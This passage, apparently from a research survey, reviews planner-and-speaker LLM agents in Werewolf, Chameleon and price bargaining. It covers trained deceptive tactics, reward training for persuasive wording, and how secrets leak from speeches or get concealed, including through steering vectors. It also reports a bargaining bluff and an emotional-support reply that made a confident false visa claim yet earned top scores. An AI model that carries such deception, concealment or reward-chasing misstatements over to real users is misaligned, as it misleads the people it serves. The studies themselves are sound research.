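Wu and colleagues also had 13 people play against their agents. Exposed werewolves had been spoiling the game for human players, so they used only the two best systems and turned the filter on. In each of 200 games, one person played with four copies of GPT-4 with the planner and four copies of the fine-tuned speaker.

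| Player | All games | Good faction | Werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with planner | 46.9% | 37.3% | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuned speaker with planner | 45.3% | 36.0% | 62.6% |
| Person | 40.5% | 35.3% | 59.4% |

The people won no more often than the agents, and Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents had no weakness people could exploit. But this is a lenient test, because a person who spots a werewolf still has only one of nine votes and has to persuade the agents.

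In games with people, the agents' werewolves won less often than in games without them, where the same two systems won about 80% of the time. Wu and colleagues link the drop to human players, who often found the werewolves suspicious even when other agents didn't. But the change of opponents may explain much of the drop, because only the earlier games included GPT-4 without the planner, which was too cautious as a villager.

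The people's observations are more informative than the win rates. They noticed that the werewolves tended to act as a group, for example by all voting for Player 3. The game reveals everyone's vote once voting ends, so a villager can see the pattern even if the speeches sounded innocent. Human werewolves on Fanlang partly avoid this, casting 15.7% of their votes against teammates.

The planner chooses the votes, so no check on wording can catch this leak. Three werewolves controlled by copies of one planner, with much the same information, are likely to vote for the same player. Training could encourage them to split their votes, but they would then have less influence over who leaves the game.

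Human werewolves sometimes vote together too, and agents can suspect them for it. Ye and colleagues describe a game in which a werewolf posed as the Seer and accused a villager, Player 9. Player 3, a human werewolf, said he trusted the Seer, which was a plausible reason to vote against Player 9. But only the three werewolves voted against Player 9, and the other five players exiled the false Seer. The next day, a villager played by MaKTO named Player 3 as a suspect because he had voted with the werewolves.

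Speeches can also hint at a role without making a claim that the filter would check. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, studied 150 Chinese Werewolf games among 12 newer models. They asked five language models to tell ordinary werewolves from ordinary villagers by a single speech, given two examples of each. The judges were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human raters found that the werewolves explained themselves more than the situation called for and made more effort to appear trustworthy.

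The judges may have relied on content as well as style, since the werewolves knew who their teammates were and some falsely claimed special roles. Cui and colleagues didn't check which statements were true, and they caution against treating the result as a lie detector. But a clue like over-explaining would pass the Werewolf filter, which checks a draft's claims against the instruction but not how hard the speaker is trying to be believed.

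## How much an instruction should specify, 2023–2026

A detailed instruction gives the speaker fewer chances to expose the agent, but it also leaves the planner to decide parts of the conversation that a language model may handle better. Designers have tried instructions ranging from finished sentences to codes that people can't read. The table shows what each kind of instruction might look like for Player 3's reply to the Seer.

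| Instruction | What Player 3's speaker might receive | What the speaker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finished sentence | "I am the real Seer, and Player 8 is a werewolf." | Nothing |
| Outline of claims | 3 is the Seer, 9 is good, 8 is a werewolf | Reasons, order and tone |
| Planned move | Vote for Player 8 | Every claim, and the reasons |
| Tactic label | Deceptive accusation | Whom to accuse, of what and why |
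| Learned code | A list of numbers | Whatever training has left open |

In price bargaining, the planned move is an offer. A planner can also fix the exact words by picking one of several drafts from the language model.

### Finished sentences for critical moments

Sato, Ozaki and Yokoyama (2024), in *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs*, describe an entry for AIWolf, a contest for programs that play Werewolf. On each turn, a language model drafts a reply. Another component, also a language model, extracts from the conversation who intends to vote for whom and what any Seer has announced. Hand-written rules then check for 14 situations and decide whether the agent sends the draft or a prepared sentence.

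One rule applies when the only player claiming to be the Seer correctly names the agent as the werewolf, which normally loses a five-player game for the agent. On its own, the language model only denied the charge and asked the others to believe it. The rule supplies a prepared sentence in which the agent claims to be the real Seer and accuses its accuser. Another rule ends the agent's part in the discussion once all the other players have indicated how they will vote.

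Ten volunteers, mostly from the researchers' laboratories, compared the agent with the same language model without the rules. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the agent's deception at 4.00 and the model's at 1.95. For how they closed discussions, the agent scored 3.90 and the model 2.90. The volunteers saw only two situations that called for deception and three that called for closing.

Naturalness fell from 4.28 to 3.60, but the prepared sentences probably didn't cause this. The judges rated naturalness in five other situations, which the researchers had not chosen to trigger a particular rule, and nobody rated how natural the prepared sentences sounded. The agent also spoke in character, for example as a princess or as a small child from an anime series, and judges complained about the child's broken grammar. So the characters seem to have made the agent less fluent, while the prepared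 sentences improved its strategy.

A prepared sentence can't reveal anything its author left out, so it strongly protects against self-incrimination. But the speaker has to stay consistent with it in later turns. Sato and colleagues found about one contradictory utterance every five games, which they attribute to the agent losing track of its own statements in a long conversation. They also expect hand-written rules to become unmanageable in games with more players.

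### A calculated price with free wording

Buyers usually do better by opening low, but the language models of 2023 rarely opened low. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models as buyers of 930 Amazon products, with a budget of 80% of the list price. The models' average opening offers ranged from 81% to 100% of their budget.

The researchers then took the price out of the model's hands. At turn *t*, out of a maximum of *t*ₘ, a formula sets the buyer's offer:

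p = (0.5 + 0.5 × t/tₘ) × B

With a budget *B* of $80 and ten turns, the buyer opens at $40 and raises its offer by $4 a turn. It accepts as soon as the seller asks for *p* or less. The language model writes only the accompanying message, which may contain flattery, complaints or pleas. The program sends the offer separately, so a wrong number in the message doesn't change the offer.

Xia and colleagues state in their abstract that completed deals rose from 26.67% to 88.88%, but none of the seven models in their results table shows that change. In sessions where both sides could gain, the models' deal rates rose from between 14% and 62% to between 76% and 90%, and the simple average rose from 35% to 83%. The biggest change came with Phi-2, a small model built mainly for programming, which followed the required format in 47 of the 930 sessions on its own and in 890 with the formula.

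The rise is real, but much of it is due to a weak seller, played by GPT-3.5. In about 5% of sessions, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no sensible deal was possible. The share of these sessions that ended in a deal also rose, to between 66% and 88%. The buyer never offered more than its budget, so the seller must have sold at a loss in these deals. Across all sessions, the seller lost money against each of the seven buyers.

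The wording still seems to have mattered. All seven buyers used the same formula, yet the average profit per valid session was about twice as high with Phi-2's messages as with those of Qwen-7B, a larger chat model. Eloquence probably doesn't explain the difference. The researchers measured deals and profits but didn't examine which messages influenced the seller.

The formula also leaks the buyer's budget, no matter how the offers are worded. The opening offer is exactly half the budget, so a seller who knows the rule can double that offer to find the budget and then wait for the last turn.

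The instructions in *FishBargain* (2025), an agent for sellers on the Chinese second-hand platform Xianyu, specify more. The planner chooses an action, such as "counter", and a "language skill". If the action needs a price, the program draws one at random from a range based on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest acceptable price. A language model then turns the action, the skill and any price into a message. A random price is harder to reverse-engineer than one set by a fixed formula, though repeated offers could still reveal the range.

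### Six tactics for one night of Werewolf

One Night Ultimate Werewolf has one night, one day of discussion and one vote. Players' roles can change during the night. The Robber, for instance, may swap roles with another player, who isn't told. A player can therefore vote without knowing which side he is on.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, first worked out how much talk can matter in a three-player version with two werewolves and a Robber. Let α be the probability that the original werewolves, after the discussion, give to the Robber not having swapped. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The researchers found an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that no player gains by leaving alone, in which the Robber can expect

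1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²)

The equilibrium requires α to be at most one half. The Robber can expect the full 1 when α is one half, but only about 0.69 when it is 0.4. The formula doesn't include his night action, so whatever he did, he should try to make the werewolves think there is exactly a 50% chance that he stayed put.

A planner that wants to shape beliefs in this way needs some control over the talk. Jin and colleagues gave it six labels. The agent can offer evidence, accuse someone, or defend itself or another player, and it can do each honestly or deceptively. "Honest" means consistent with what the speaker knows or believes, and "deceptive" means the opposite. A turn has three steps:

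1. A language model reads the discussion and writes down what it believes about everyone's role.
2. The planner, a small network, receives the discussion and these beliefs as a list of numbers and picks a label.
3. The language model writes the speech, with the label added to its prompt.

The planner learned from recorded games between GPT-4 agents, because generating new speeches during training would have been too slow. It estimates Q(s, z), the result to expect from tactic *z* in situation *s*, by minimizing

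L = ρ × [log Σ exp Q(s, z) − Q(s, z′)] + ½ × (Q(s, z′) − target)²

where *z′* is the tactic in the recording, the sum runs over all six tactics, and ρ is a weight. The squared term pulls the estimate towards the recorded result, or towards the estimate for the next turn if the game isn't over. The term in brackets pushes down the estimates for tactics that the recordings don't contain. Without it, the planner could favor a tactic merely because no recorded game had shown it failing.

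A label specifies far less than the Werewolf outline. "Deceptive accusation" means that the speaker should accuse someone falsely, but it doesn't specify whom, of what or on what grounds. It also gives a filter little to check a draft against. A program could check that a draft accuses somebody, but it would have to compare the draft with the speaker's private beliefs to check that the accusation is deceptive.

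To test the labels, the researchers put their agent in one seat of a five-player game and changed how it picked its tactic. They ran each version 30 times.

| How the agent picked its tactic | Wins against Gemini agents | Wins against GPT-4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 40% | 32% |
| At random | 37% | 32% |
| The language model chose | 62% | 37% |
| The trained planner chose | 70% | 50% |

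Random labels didn't help, so merely having a label isn't enough. Most of the improvement against Gemini came from having the language model choose a tactic before it spoke. The trained planner added a further gain, but with 30 games per version, that could easily be chance. The planner also didn't clearly make the agent less suspicious, since against GPT-4 agents, the agent drew an average of 1.87 votes a game both with the planner and with no tactic.

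Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, later ran the same designs with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 500 games among mixed agents. The trained planner still did best, at 48.5%, against 45.9% for labels that the model chose itself and 43.5% for no labels. However, it helped only the werewolves, whereas in the original tests it had mainly helped the villagers.

### When the instruction gets in the way

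Planners that choose tactic labels are also common outside games. In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2024), Deng, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to choose a strategy at each turn and used a large language model to write the reply. The network learns first from example dialogues and then from conversations with a simulated user (Ma, Chen and colleagues, *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, 2026).

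Ma and colleagues tested this planner and some looser kinds of guidance with GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, as the speaker. The tasks were comforting someone, persuading someone to donate to charity, and buying an item from a Craigslist advertisement. The comforting task had eight labels, such as "question" and "reflection of feelings". The donation task had 13, including "foot in the door", which means asking for a small commitment first. Another language model played the user and, separately, scored the results of 100 conversations per task.

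| What GPT-5.5 received | Emotional improvement (0–4) | Feasible plan (0–4) | Donation score (0–1) | Bargaining score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.18 | 2.63 | 0.450 | 0.484 |
| Label from the trained planner | 2.24 | 2.44 | 0.430 | 0.489 |
| Label rewritten as an instruction | 2.16 | 1.62 | 0.400 | 0.456 |
| Advice from an "expert" model | 1.96 | 3.09 | 0.420 | 0.433 |

The trained planner made almost no difference. In the donation task, for example, the difference was 0.02, or two conversations out of 100. Plans were much less feasible when labels were rewritten as instructions. With expert advice, users ended up with better plans but felt less comforted.

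The same advice format raised the overall comforting score from 0.601 to 0.632 with GPT-5.5 as the speaker, but lowered it from 0.539 to 0.407 with a smaller speaker, Qwen3-14B. The smaller model may have followed the advice badly, or it may have received worse advice.

These results help explain why control sometimes improves quality and sometimes reduces it. CICERO's speaker could not reliably work out good moves, and the buyers of 2023 could not hold a low price, so instructions supplied what they lacked. GPT-5.5 can already time its questions and suggestions well, so a label adds little, and a badly chosen one can make the reply worse.

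### Picking from the model's own proposals

One way to avoid unsuitable instructions is to have the language model suggest actions and the planner choose among them. Xu and colleagues built their Werewolf agent this way in 2023. Wu and colleagues compared three designs in one game, and a modified version of this agent ranked between the moves-only agent and the full-outline agent.

Zhang and colleagues reran Xu and colleagues' method with a newer model. Among mixed agents, the method won 36.7% of its games, hardly more than the 35.0% won by ReAct, an agent that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The difference was much larger in 80 games that each included one person, where the method won 39.0% compared with ReAct's 20.7%. It also received fewer votes from the human player, an average of 0.70 a game compared with 1.58 for ReAct. These results depend on votes and night actions as well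 as speech, so better wording may not explain the difference.

The dialogue agent DialogXpert applies the idea to tactics instead of finished speeches. A language model proposes several actions, and a small network picks the one with the best expected result. In *DialogXpert* (2025), the prompt for a buyer contains the product, the target price, the conversation so far and a line for the chosen action. The speaker must name the seller's emotion in one word and then reply in one short, persuasive sentence. The planner therefore has only loose control over the tactic, although the prompt strictly limits the reply's length. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, DialogXpert with GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5 with no instruction.

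### Instructions that people can't read

Someone has to write a list of labels for each new task. Jin and colleagues count this among the main limitations of their method and suggest that future planners automatically discover tactics from game records.

Two other projects had networks learn the instructions. In *Dialogue Action Tokens* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues steer a language model with learned tokens instead of words. Ma and colleagues cite it as an example of freezing the language model so that training on reward can't degrade its language. In *Simulation-free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (2025), Tao He and colleagues have a network learn hidden representations of strategies without a simulated user. Both projects extend Yarats and Lewis's use of 50 learned codes for bargaining messages.

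Learned codes can capture distinctions that nobody thought to name, but they make leaks harder to trace. If Player 3's speaker confesses, an engineer can check an outline to see whether the plan contained the confession or the speaker added it. To find this out from a code, the engineer would have to collect many speeches written from it and work out what they have in common.

A filter that compares claims with the instruction stops working too, because a list of numbers contains no claims. A filter like the one CICERO used to estimate how a message would affect the recipient could still work, since it evaluates the draft's likely result.

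### Rewarding the wording as well

All these planners leave the wording to a speaker that isn't trained with reward. This keeps reward training from degrading the speaker's language, but the speaker also can't learn which wording persuades people. In 2025, some researchers began using reward to train the wording again.

Zhang and colleagues start with a complete draft, which any existing agent can supply. A smaller model, the Refiner, rewrites the draft to influence the next player. In training, the agent's main language model first lists three replies that it would like to hear from that player and three that it would not. The Refiner writes eight versions of the speech, and a separate frozen model estimates how probable each version makes those replies. The reward is

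R = Σ log P(wanted reply) − Σ log P(unwanted reply)

If a version doubles the probability of one wanted reply and leaves the others unchanged, its reward rises by about 0.69. Training makes a version more likely if it scores above the average of the eight. It also penalizes the Refiner for moving too far from its original behavior, much as CICERO's planner was penalized for departing from human play.

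The Refiner raised ReAct's win rate from 35.0% to 39.7% in Werewolf and from 48.7% to 56.4% in Avalon. It also helped agents that already had a trained planner, raising the win rate of the one with Jin and colleagues' labels from 48.5% to 51.5% in One Night Ultimate Werewolf. In a separate test, rewarding only the wanted replies produced most of the gain, while penalizing only the unwanted ones produced almost none.

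The Refiner can change even a complete draft, which seems to be the tightest possible instruction. The reward doesn't measure whether the new version keeps the draft's claims. The penalty gives those claims some indirect protection, because the untrained Refiner presumably stays fairly close to its input.

### Separate credit for tactic and words

Two versions of the same price proposal can have very different results, and a planner that learns only from labels can't tell them apart. Ma and colleagues therefore trained one model, Qwen3-14B, to write a label and then an utterance, with separate credit for each. Let *V* be the final score to expect before the model picks a label, *U* the score to expect once it has picked one, and *Q* the score to expect once it has also chosen the words. Then

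Q − V = (U − V) + (Q − U)

The label's credit is U − V, and the wording's credit is Q − U. Suppose the expected score starts at 0.40 (V), rises to 0.50 (U) with the label "propose price", and falls to 0.45 (Q) with a clumsy proposal. The label's credit is then +0.10 and the wording's is −0.05. A single shared credit of +0.05 would have made the clumsy wording more likely.

To estimate these values, the program returns to the same point in a conversation, tries two labels with two wordings each, and continues all four conversations to the end. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on the three tasks.

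| Version | Emotional support | Donation | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.539 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| Planner that picks labels only | 0.540 | 0.350 | 0.375 |
| Supervised training only | 0.582 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| Label and wording, shared value estimate | 0.549 | 0.380 | 0.389 |
| Label and wording, separate estimates | 0.624 | 0.460 | 0.491 |

The combined method did best, but the comparison with the label planner is uneven because the combined model began with supervised training on human dialogues and on dialogues written by GPT-5.5. That training alone put it ahead of the label planner and accounts for at least half of the final gap.

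Reward training left the version with a shared value estimate worse than it had been after supervised training. Evidently, rewarding words and tactics together isn't enough without a way to determine which of them earned the reward. Ma and colleagues also discuss a third design, which rewards whole utterances without labels, but they didn't train one under the same conditions, so the three designs can't be ranked from their results.

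### Rewarding everything at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used the same Amazon products but departed furthest from using a calculated price. Their buyer, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, writes private reasoning, a message and a formal offer. Its reward depends only on the final price, apart from penalties for exceeding the budget or breaking the format.

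Early in training, the buyer learned to open so low that sellers walked away. It then learned to concede, and later to open low again without losing the deal. On products it hadn't seen in training, its average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.40. In one example with a $56 budget, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56. The trained model opened at $10 and bought the item for $30.

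Liu and colleagues attribute the later gains to persuasion, because conversations grew longer while the share of deals held steady. But the model was learning to set prices and choose words at the same time, so better-timed concessions could produce the same pattern.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes similar training for a seller facing several buyers. Completed deals rose from 35.5% to 82.8%, and sales below cost fell from 14.8% to zero.

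### Does language drift return?

These researchers' published dialogues are in readable English, without the repeated "to me" of 2017. The reward doesn't explain this, because Ma and colleagues' method, as in 2017, gives a word credit whether or not it is good English.

The main difference is probably the starting point. The 2017 bargaining network learned English from a few thousand short dialogues, whereas the newer models are already fluent and need only adjust how they use language. Zhang and colleagues penalize departures from the original model. Ma and colleagues do not, but they limit the size of each update and train only a small set of added parameters. Their simulated user is a fixed language model, like the fixed practice partner of 2017.

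None of this guarantees readable language. Sullivan and Koller proved that a reward for the result alone sets no limit on drift, and the limit on each update doesn't stop small changes from adding up. The training runs were also short, at 250 to 300 steps for Ma and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues report that the refined agents' speeches grew longer, probably because extra rhetorical detail earned more reward. Longer speeches could become a weakness in Werewolf, where over-explaining can give a werewolf away, but human players voted against the refined agents less often.

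In Ma and colleagues' tests, five people compared the trained Qwen model with GPT-5.5 without knowing which was which. They found Qwen more persuasive in the donation and bargaining tasks, by net margins of 13 and 15 percentage points, but less natural, by 9 and 10 points. These results could reflect a trade-off between effectiveness and fluency, but they could also reflect other differences between the models, since GPT-5.5 is stronger. The researchers didn't have people compare the trained Qwen with its version from before reward training, which would have shown whether the reward made it less natural.

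Accuracy may be at greater risk than grammar. Liu and colleagues' buyer told the seller "I can go no higher" at $30, with $26 of its budget left. The reward encouraged this ordinary bluff. In one of Ma and colleagues' emotional support dialogues, the speaker assured an American graduate, in capital letters, that they qualified for a British youth visa. The researchers call the claim overconfident and say it needs checking. The conversation still received the highest possible score because the user felt better and had a plan.

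## Telling the speaker to conceal, or not telling it the secret

Many speakers receive the agent's private information with the instruction, along with a warning not to reveal it. In 2023, GPT-3.5 often failed to follow such warnings when it spoke for werewolves. Newer models follow instructions much better, but their speeches can still give a secret away through hints. The alternative is to leave the secret out of the speaker's prompt. The speaker then can't reveal the secret on its own, although the instruction may still give it away.

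### Hints in The Chameleon

In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had language models play The Chameleon, a party game that is almost entirely about hints. The paper first appeared in January 2025, and a later version added GPT-5.

All the players see a category and a list of words, such as 16 historical periods. Everyone except one player, the chameleon, also learns which word is the secret. The players take turns in random order, each saying a single word related to the secret, and the chameleon has to bluff. The players then vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if they pick the wrong player. If they catch it, it can still win by guessing the secret in one try. The researchers left out the discussion that normally comes before the vote.

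These agents have no separate planner. When a clue is a single word, choosing its content is nearly the same as choosing its wording, so the game mainly tests whether a model can judge how much a clue reveals.

For their analysis, Karabag and colleagues assumed that the informed players agree on a strategy beforehand, and that the chameleon knows the strategy but not the word. Suppose the players choose a concealing strategy, in which the clues look much the same whatever the secret is. Let α be the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clues for any two words. With *N* players and *K* words, the informed players' chance of winning is then at most

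1/N + ((N − 1)/N²) × √((K − 1)α/K)

When α is small, this is barely above 1/N, the chance of catching the chameleon by luck. The chameleon can pick a word from the list and give a clue for it, and nobody can tell that clue from a real one.

In a revealing strategy, every word has its own recognizable clues. The players may catch the chameleon, but it can then work out the secret by comparing the clues with the list. Each additional player gives it more evidence, so the informed players' chance of winning shrinks exponentially as *N* grows.

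A trivial strategy sets a useful minimum. Every informed player says something unrelated to the secret, and they all vote for whoever spoke first. That player is the chameleon with probability 1/N. The chameleon has learned nothing from the clues, so its guess is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. The informed players therefore win with probability

(1/N) × (K − 1)/K = (K − 1)/(NK)

With four players and 16 words, this is 15/64, or about 23%.

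Players can do better by ruling words out gradually. Suppose four players have 15 words, and each clue names the words that are still possible. The first clue leaves 12 words, and the next three leave nine, six and three. An informed player never drops the secret, but the chameleon may drop it by accident and expose itself. The informed players who come later then give no useful information, so the chameleon has to guess among the three words it dropped. By the researchers' formula, this strategy wins at least 33% of the time. The strategy needs a code the players have agreed on, though, and ordinary one-word clues can't express it.

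### Good detectives who give away the word

Karabag and colleagues ran 100 four-player games for each model, with 16 words per category. In the games below, the same model controlled all four players.

| Model | Informed players won | They caught the chameleon | Caught chameleon guessed the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 66% | 91% |
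| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 57% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 44% | 86% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 38% | 71% |

Every model did worse than the trivial strategy. GPT-5 won none of its 84 valid games, while the trivial strategy would have won about 20, so bad luck can't explain the result. GPT-5 was good at spotting the chameleon, but its clues always gave the chameleon enough information to find the word. The comparison is a little unfair because the models had no chance to agree on a strategy, but they could have given vaguer clues without agreeing on one.

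One clue was often enough to reveal the secret. When the researchers showed a GPT-4.1 chameleon only the first informed player's clue, it guessed the secret about 85% of the time, and with all the clues it reached about 95%. When the secret was Burger King, in a list of fast-food chains, Llama's players said "Whopper", "Bun" and "Patty". The later clues added little, but the first had already given the secret away.

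How much a clue reveals also depends on who hears it. Qwen3 players won 11% of their games against a Qwen3 chameleon but only 2% against a GPT-5 chameleon. GPT-5 guessed the secret word in 91% of the games where the players caught it. An agent that practises only against copies of itself may therefore learn to give hints that reveal the secret to a stronger listener.

### Asking for less, and steering towards less

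The researchers then told the informed players how much to reveal, on a scale from 1 (very cryptic) to 10 (highly revealing). To see whether the models represented this request internally, they collected hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text, from the middle layers in 700 games. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most. In Llama, the position of the hidden states along the main direction closely followed the requested level. Without any request, Llama's hidden states fell at about level 6.

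Llama therefore registered the request, but its clues didn't change enough to win more games. Karabag and colleagues next changed the hidden state directly, using a *steering vector*. They ran four games from one category, once at level 3 and once at level 9, and averaged the hidden states for each level. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gave a direction *v* that points towards concealment. Whenever an informed player chose a clue, the program replaced its hidden state *h* with

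h′ = h + s × v

where *s* is the strength of the push. The steered players received no request to be cryptic. The table compares the methods, again with the same model as the chameleon.

| Version | Informed players won | They caught the chameleon | Caught chameleon guessed the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 44% | 86% |
| Llama, told to be very cryptic | 7% | 22% | 68% |
| Llama, steered | 11% | 21% | 48% |
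| Qwen3 | 11% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen3, told to be very cryptic | 13% | 40% | 68% |
| Qwen3, steered | 18% | 41% | 56% |

Asking the players to be cryptic made Llama's secret somewhat harder to guess, but they then caught the chameleon only half as often, so they won no more games. Steering reduced the leaks further, and for Llama the fall from 86% to 48% is too large to be due to chance. The higher win rates with steering could be due to chance, and even the steered players stayed below the trivial strategy's 23%. Against a GPT-5 chameleon, steering still lowered the share of correct guesses from 82% to 63% for Llama, but barely changed it for Qwen3 (91% to 88%).

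After steering, the clues became vaguer. For "scarf", Llama's clues changed from "Neck", "Wool" and "Knit" to "Fabric", "Texture" and "Pattern". For Burger King, the new clues were "Sandwich", "Fries" and "Vessel", the last of which fits nothing on the list. Steering Llama required a strength of 16, although 6 covers the whole range that instructions can produce.

A Werewolf speaker would be harder to steer. This vector pushes the model to reveal less in general, whereas a werewolf has to hide one fact while stating several others firmly. Steering might therefore also make the accusation that the planner specified vaguer. It also requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies don't offer for their closed models.

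### Secrets that come out in explanations

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, August 2026) tested secret-keeping with the discussion included. Ten models played 22 games in which fixed rules, not a judge, decide the result. In its version of Chameleon, five players give clues, and then each speaks once before the vote. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. None of the ten is among the strongest models of late 2026.

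Half of the models gave away their side's secret by using the secret word itself as a clue. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, did this in every game. In one game, the secret was "sleet" and all four of its informed players gave that word as their clue. Similarly, in Spyfall, where everyone except a spy knows a shared location, six models named the location in 19% to 82% of the games they played on the informed side.

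GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never used the secret word as a clue, but they named it during the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players hinted at rugby with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and one of them then explained that these clues "all point to rugby". The players were trying to justify their suspicions, and the obvious way to do that is to show how well each clue fits the word.

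A caught chameleon guessed the word in 63% of games where someone had said the word in discussion, and in 15% where nobody had. Saying the word may not explain the whole gap, since different models played the two sets of games. The 15% is also far below the guessing rates Karabag and colleagues found from clues alone, probably in part because many of the chameleons here were much smaller models.

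The prompt may be partly responsible for these leaks. The rules listed the chameleon among the players in the discussion, and the transcript included its messages, but nothing warned the other players that the chameleon would read their messages. A plain warning might prevent some of the leaks. The result still matters for divided agents, because the Werewolf outline also lets the speaker choose the reasons for an accusation.

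He and colleagues compared how well models kept secrets in the two games with their scores on outside tests. FANToM tests whether a model can tell what the people in a conversation know and believe, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. PrivacyLens tests whether a model recognizes that sharing something would be inappropriate. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test general knowledge and reasoning.

| Outside test | Correlation with secret-keeping |
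|---|---|
| FANToM | 0.85 in Chameleon, 0.91 in Spyfall |
| PrivacyLens | 0.76 in Chameleon, 0.65 in Spyfall |
| MMLU-Pro and GPQA | 0.34 to 0.51 across both games |

Keeping a secret seems to depend more on tracking what others know than on general knowledge, but correlations across ten models are imprecise. Results on a third test, ConfAIde, didn't fit this pattern at first (−0.32 and 0.09), because its scoring counted a leak whenever a model named the person concerned, even outside the reply it proposed. When the researchers scored only the reply, the correlations rose to 0.37 and 0.73. The Chameleon measure also counts only the words given as clues, so GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o get perfect scores despite what they said later in discussion.

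### Does naming a secret make it slip out?

A warning such as "don't reveal that you are a werewolf" repeats the secret in the prompt. People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more, and several groups have looked for a similar effect in language models.

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) tested older models on conversations that tended to lead towards a forbidden topic. They compared how often each model mentioned the topic with and without an instruction to avoid it.

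| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The instruction made the smallest model slightly worse and clearly helped GPT-4. Training the two OpenHermes models on pairs of replies, one with the topic and one without it, also helped. With the same instruction, their rates then fell to 17% and 15%.

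*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a rebound in open models, based on 5,000 prompts containing "do not mention X". Its main measure compares the probability of X soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text. This doesn't isolate the effect of the prohibition, because a word is often more likely shortly after it has been used, whether or not it was forbidden. The study also measured probabilities, not written replies. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest of the nine models tested, showed little or no rebound.

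Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, made a more direct comparison with one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each of 2,500 prompts had one natural answer, such as the capital of France, and the model had to answer in one word without using it. Let P₀ be the probability of the natural answer when nothing forbids it. The chance that the model used the word anyway was roughly

σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This gives about 5% for a word that the model would almost never have used and 45% for one it was certain to use.

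Rana called a prompt a failure if the model's most likely answer still contained the forbidden word. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes, or about 16% of all the prompts. In most failures, the prohibition had too little effect. Words that were unlikely to begin with were an exception. Only 62 of those 1,004 prompts failed, but in those failures the prohibition raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points. These prompts may be the closest parallel to a werewolf's warning, because a speaker would also seldom confess unprompted, but they tested one-word answers from a small model, not speeches.

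Naming the forbidden words helps when a speaker would otherwise be likely to use them. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had models play Taboo in Italian, where a player describes a word without using five related ones. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions without the list of forbidden words and in 91.2% with it. Steering its hidden state away from those words, without listing them in the prompt, raised the rate to only 55.7%.

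Measurements of models' hidden states also suggest that forbidding a concept doesn't remove it, but doesn't usually strengthen it either. According to *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a forbidden concept remains easy to detect, though less so than one the prompt simply mentions. A concept the prompt never mentions is far less detectable.

A model may reveal a secret word without writing it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave each of five leading models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and had them write a story. The word never appeared in any story. Another model then saw two stories written with different secrets and tried to match a word to the right story. It succeeded up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because the secret influenced the topics, images and settings. When the researchers told the writing models to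 actively hide the word, the models steered their stories away from it, which was also detectable.

Some models conceal secrets much better than others. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a decoder to recover a short secret number from ordinary replies by models that were told to keep it private. The decoder worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 but did no better than chance on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. A Werewolf player has no such decoder and hears only a few speeches, so leaks this faint may not matter in a game. But they show that telling a model to conceal a secret can't guarantee secrecy, even if the model is capable.

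### A speaker that never receives the secret

Suppose the speaker's prompt contains only public facts and the planner's instruction. Call the secret *S*, the public facts *X*, the instruction *M* and the speech *U*. The *mutual information* I(S; U | X) is the average number of bits that the speech reveals about the secret to someone who already has the public facts. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, gives

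I(S; U | X) ≤ I(S; M | X)

The speech can't reveal more about the secret than the instruction does. To prove this, add up what the instruction and the speech reveal together, in either order:

I(S; M | X) + I(S; U | M, X) = I(S; U | X) + I(S; M | U, X)

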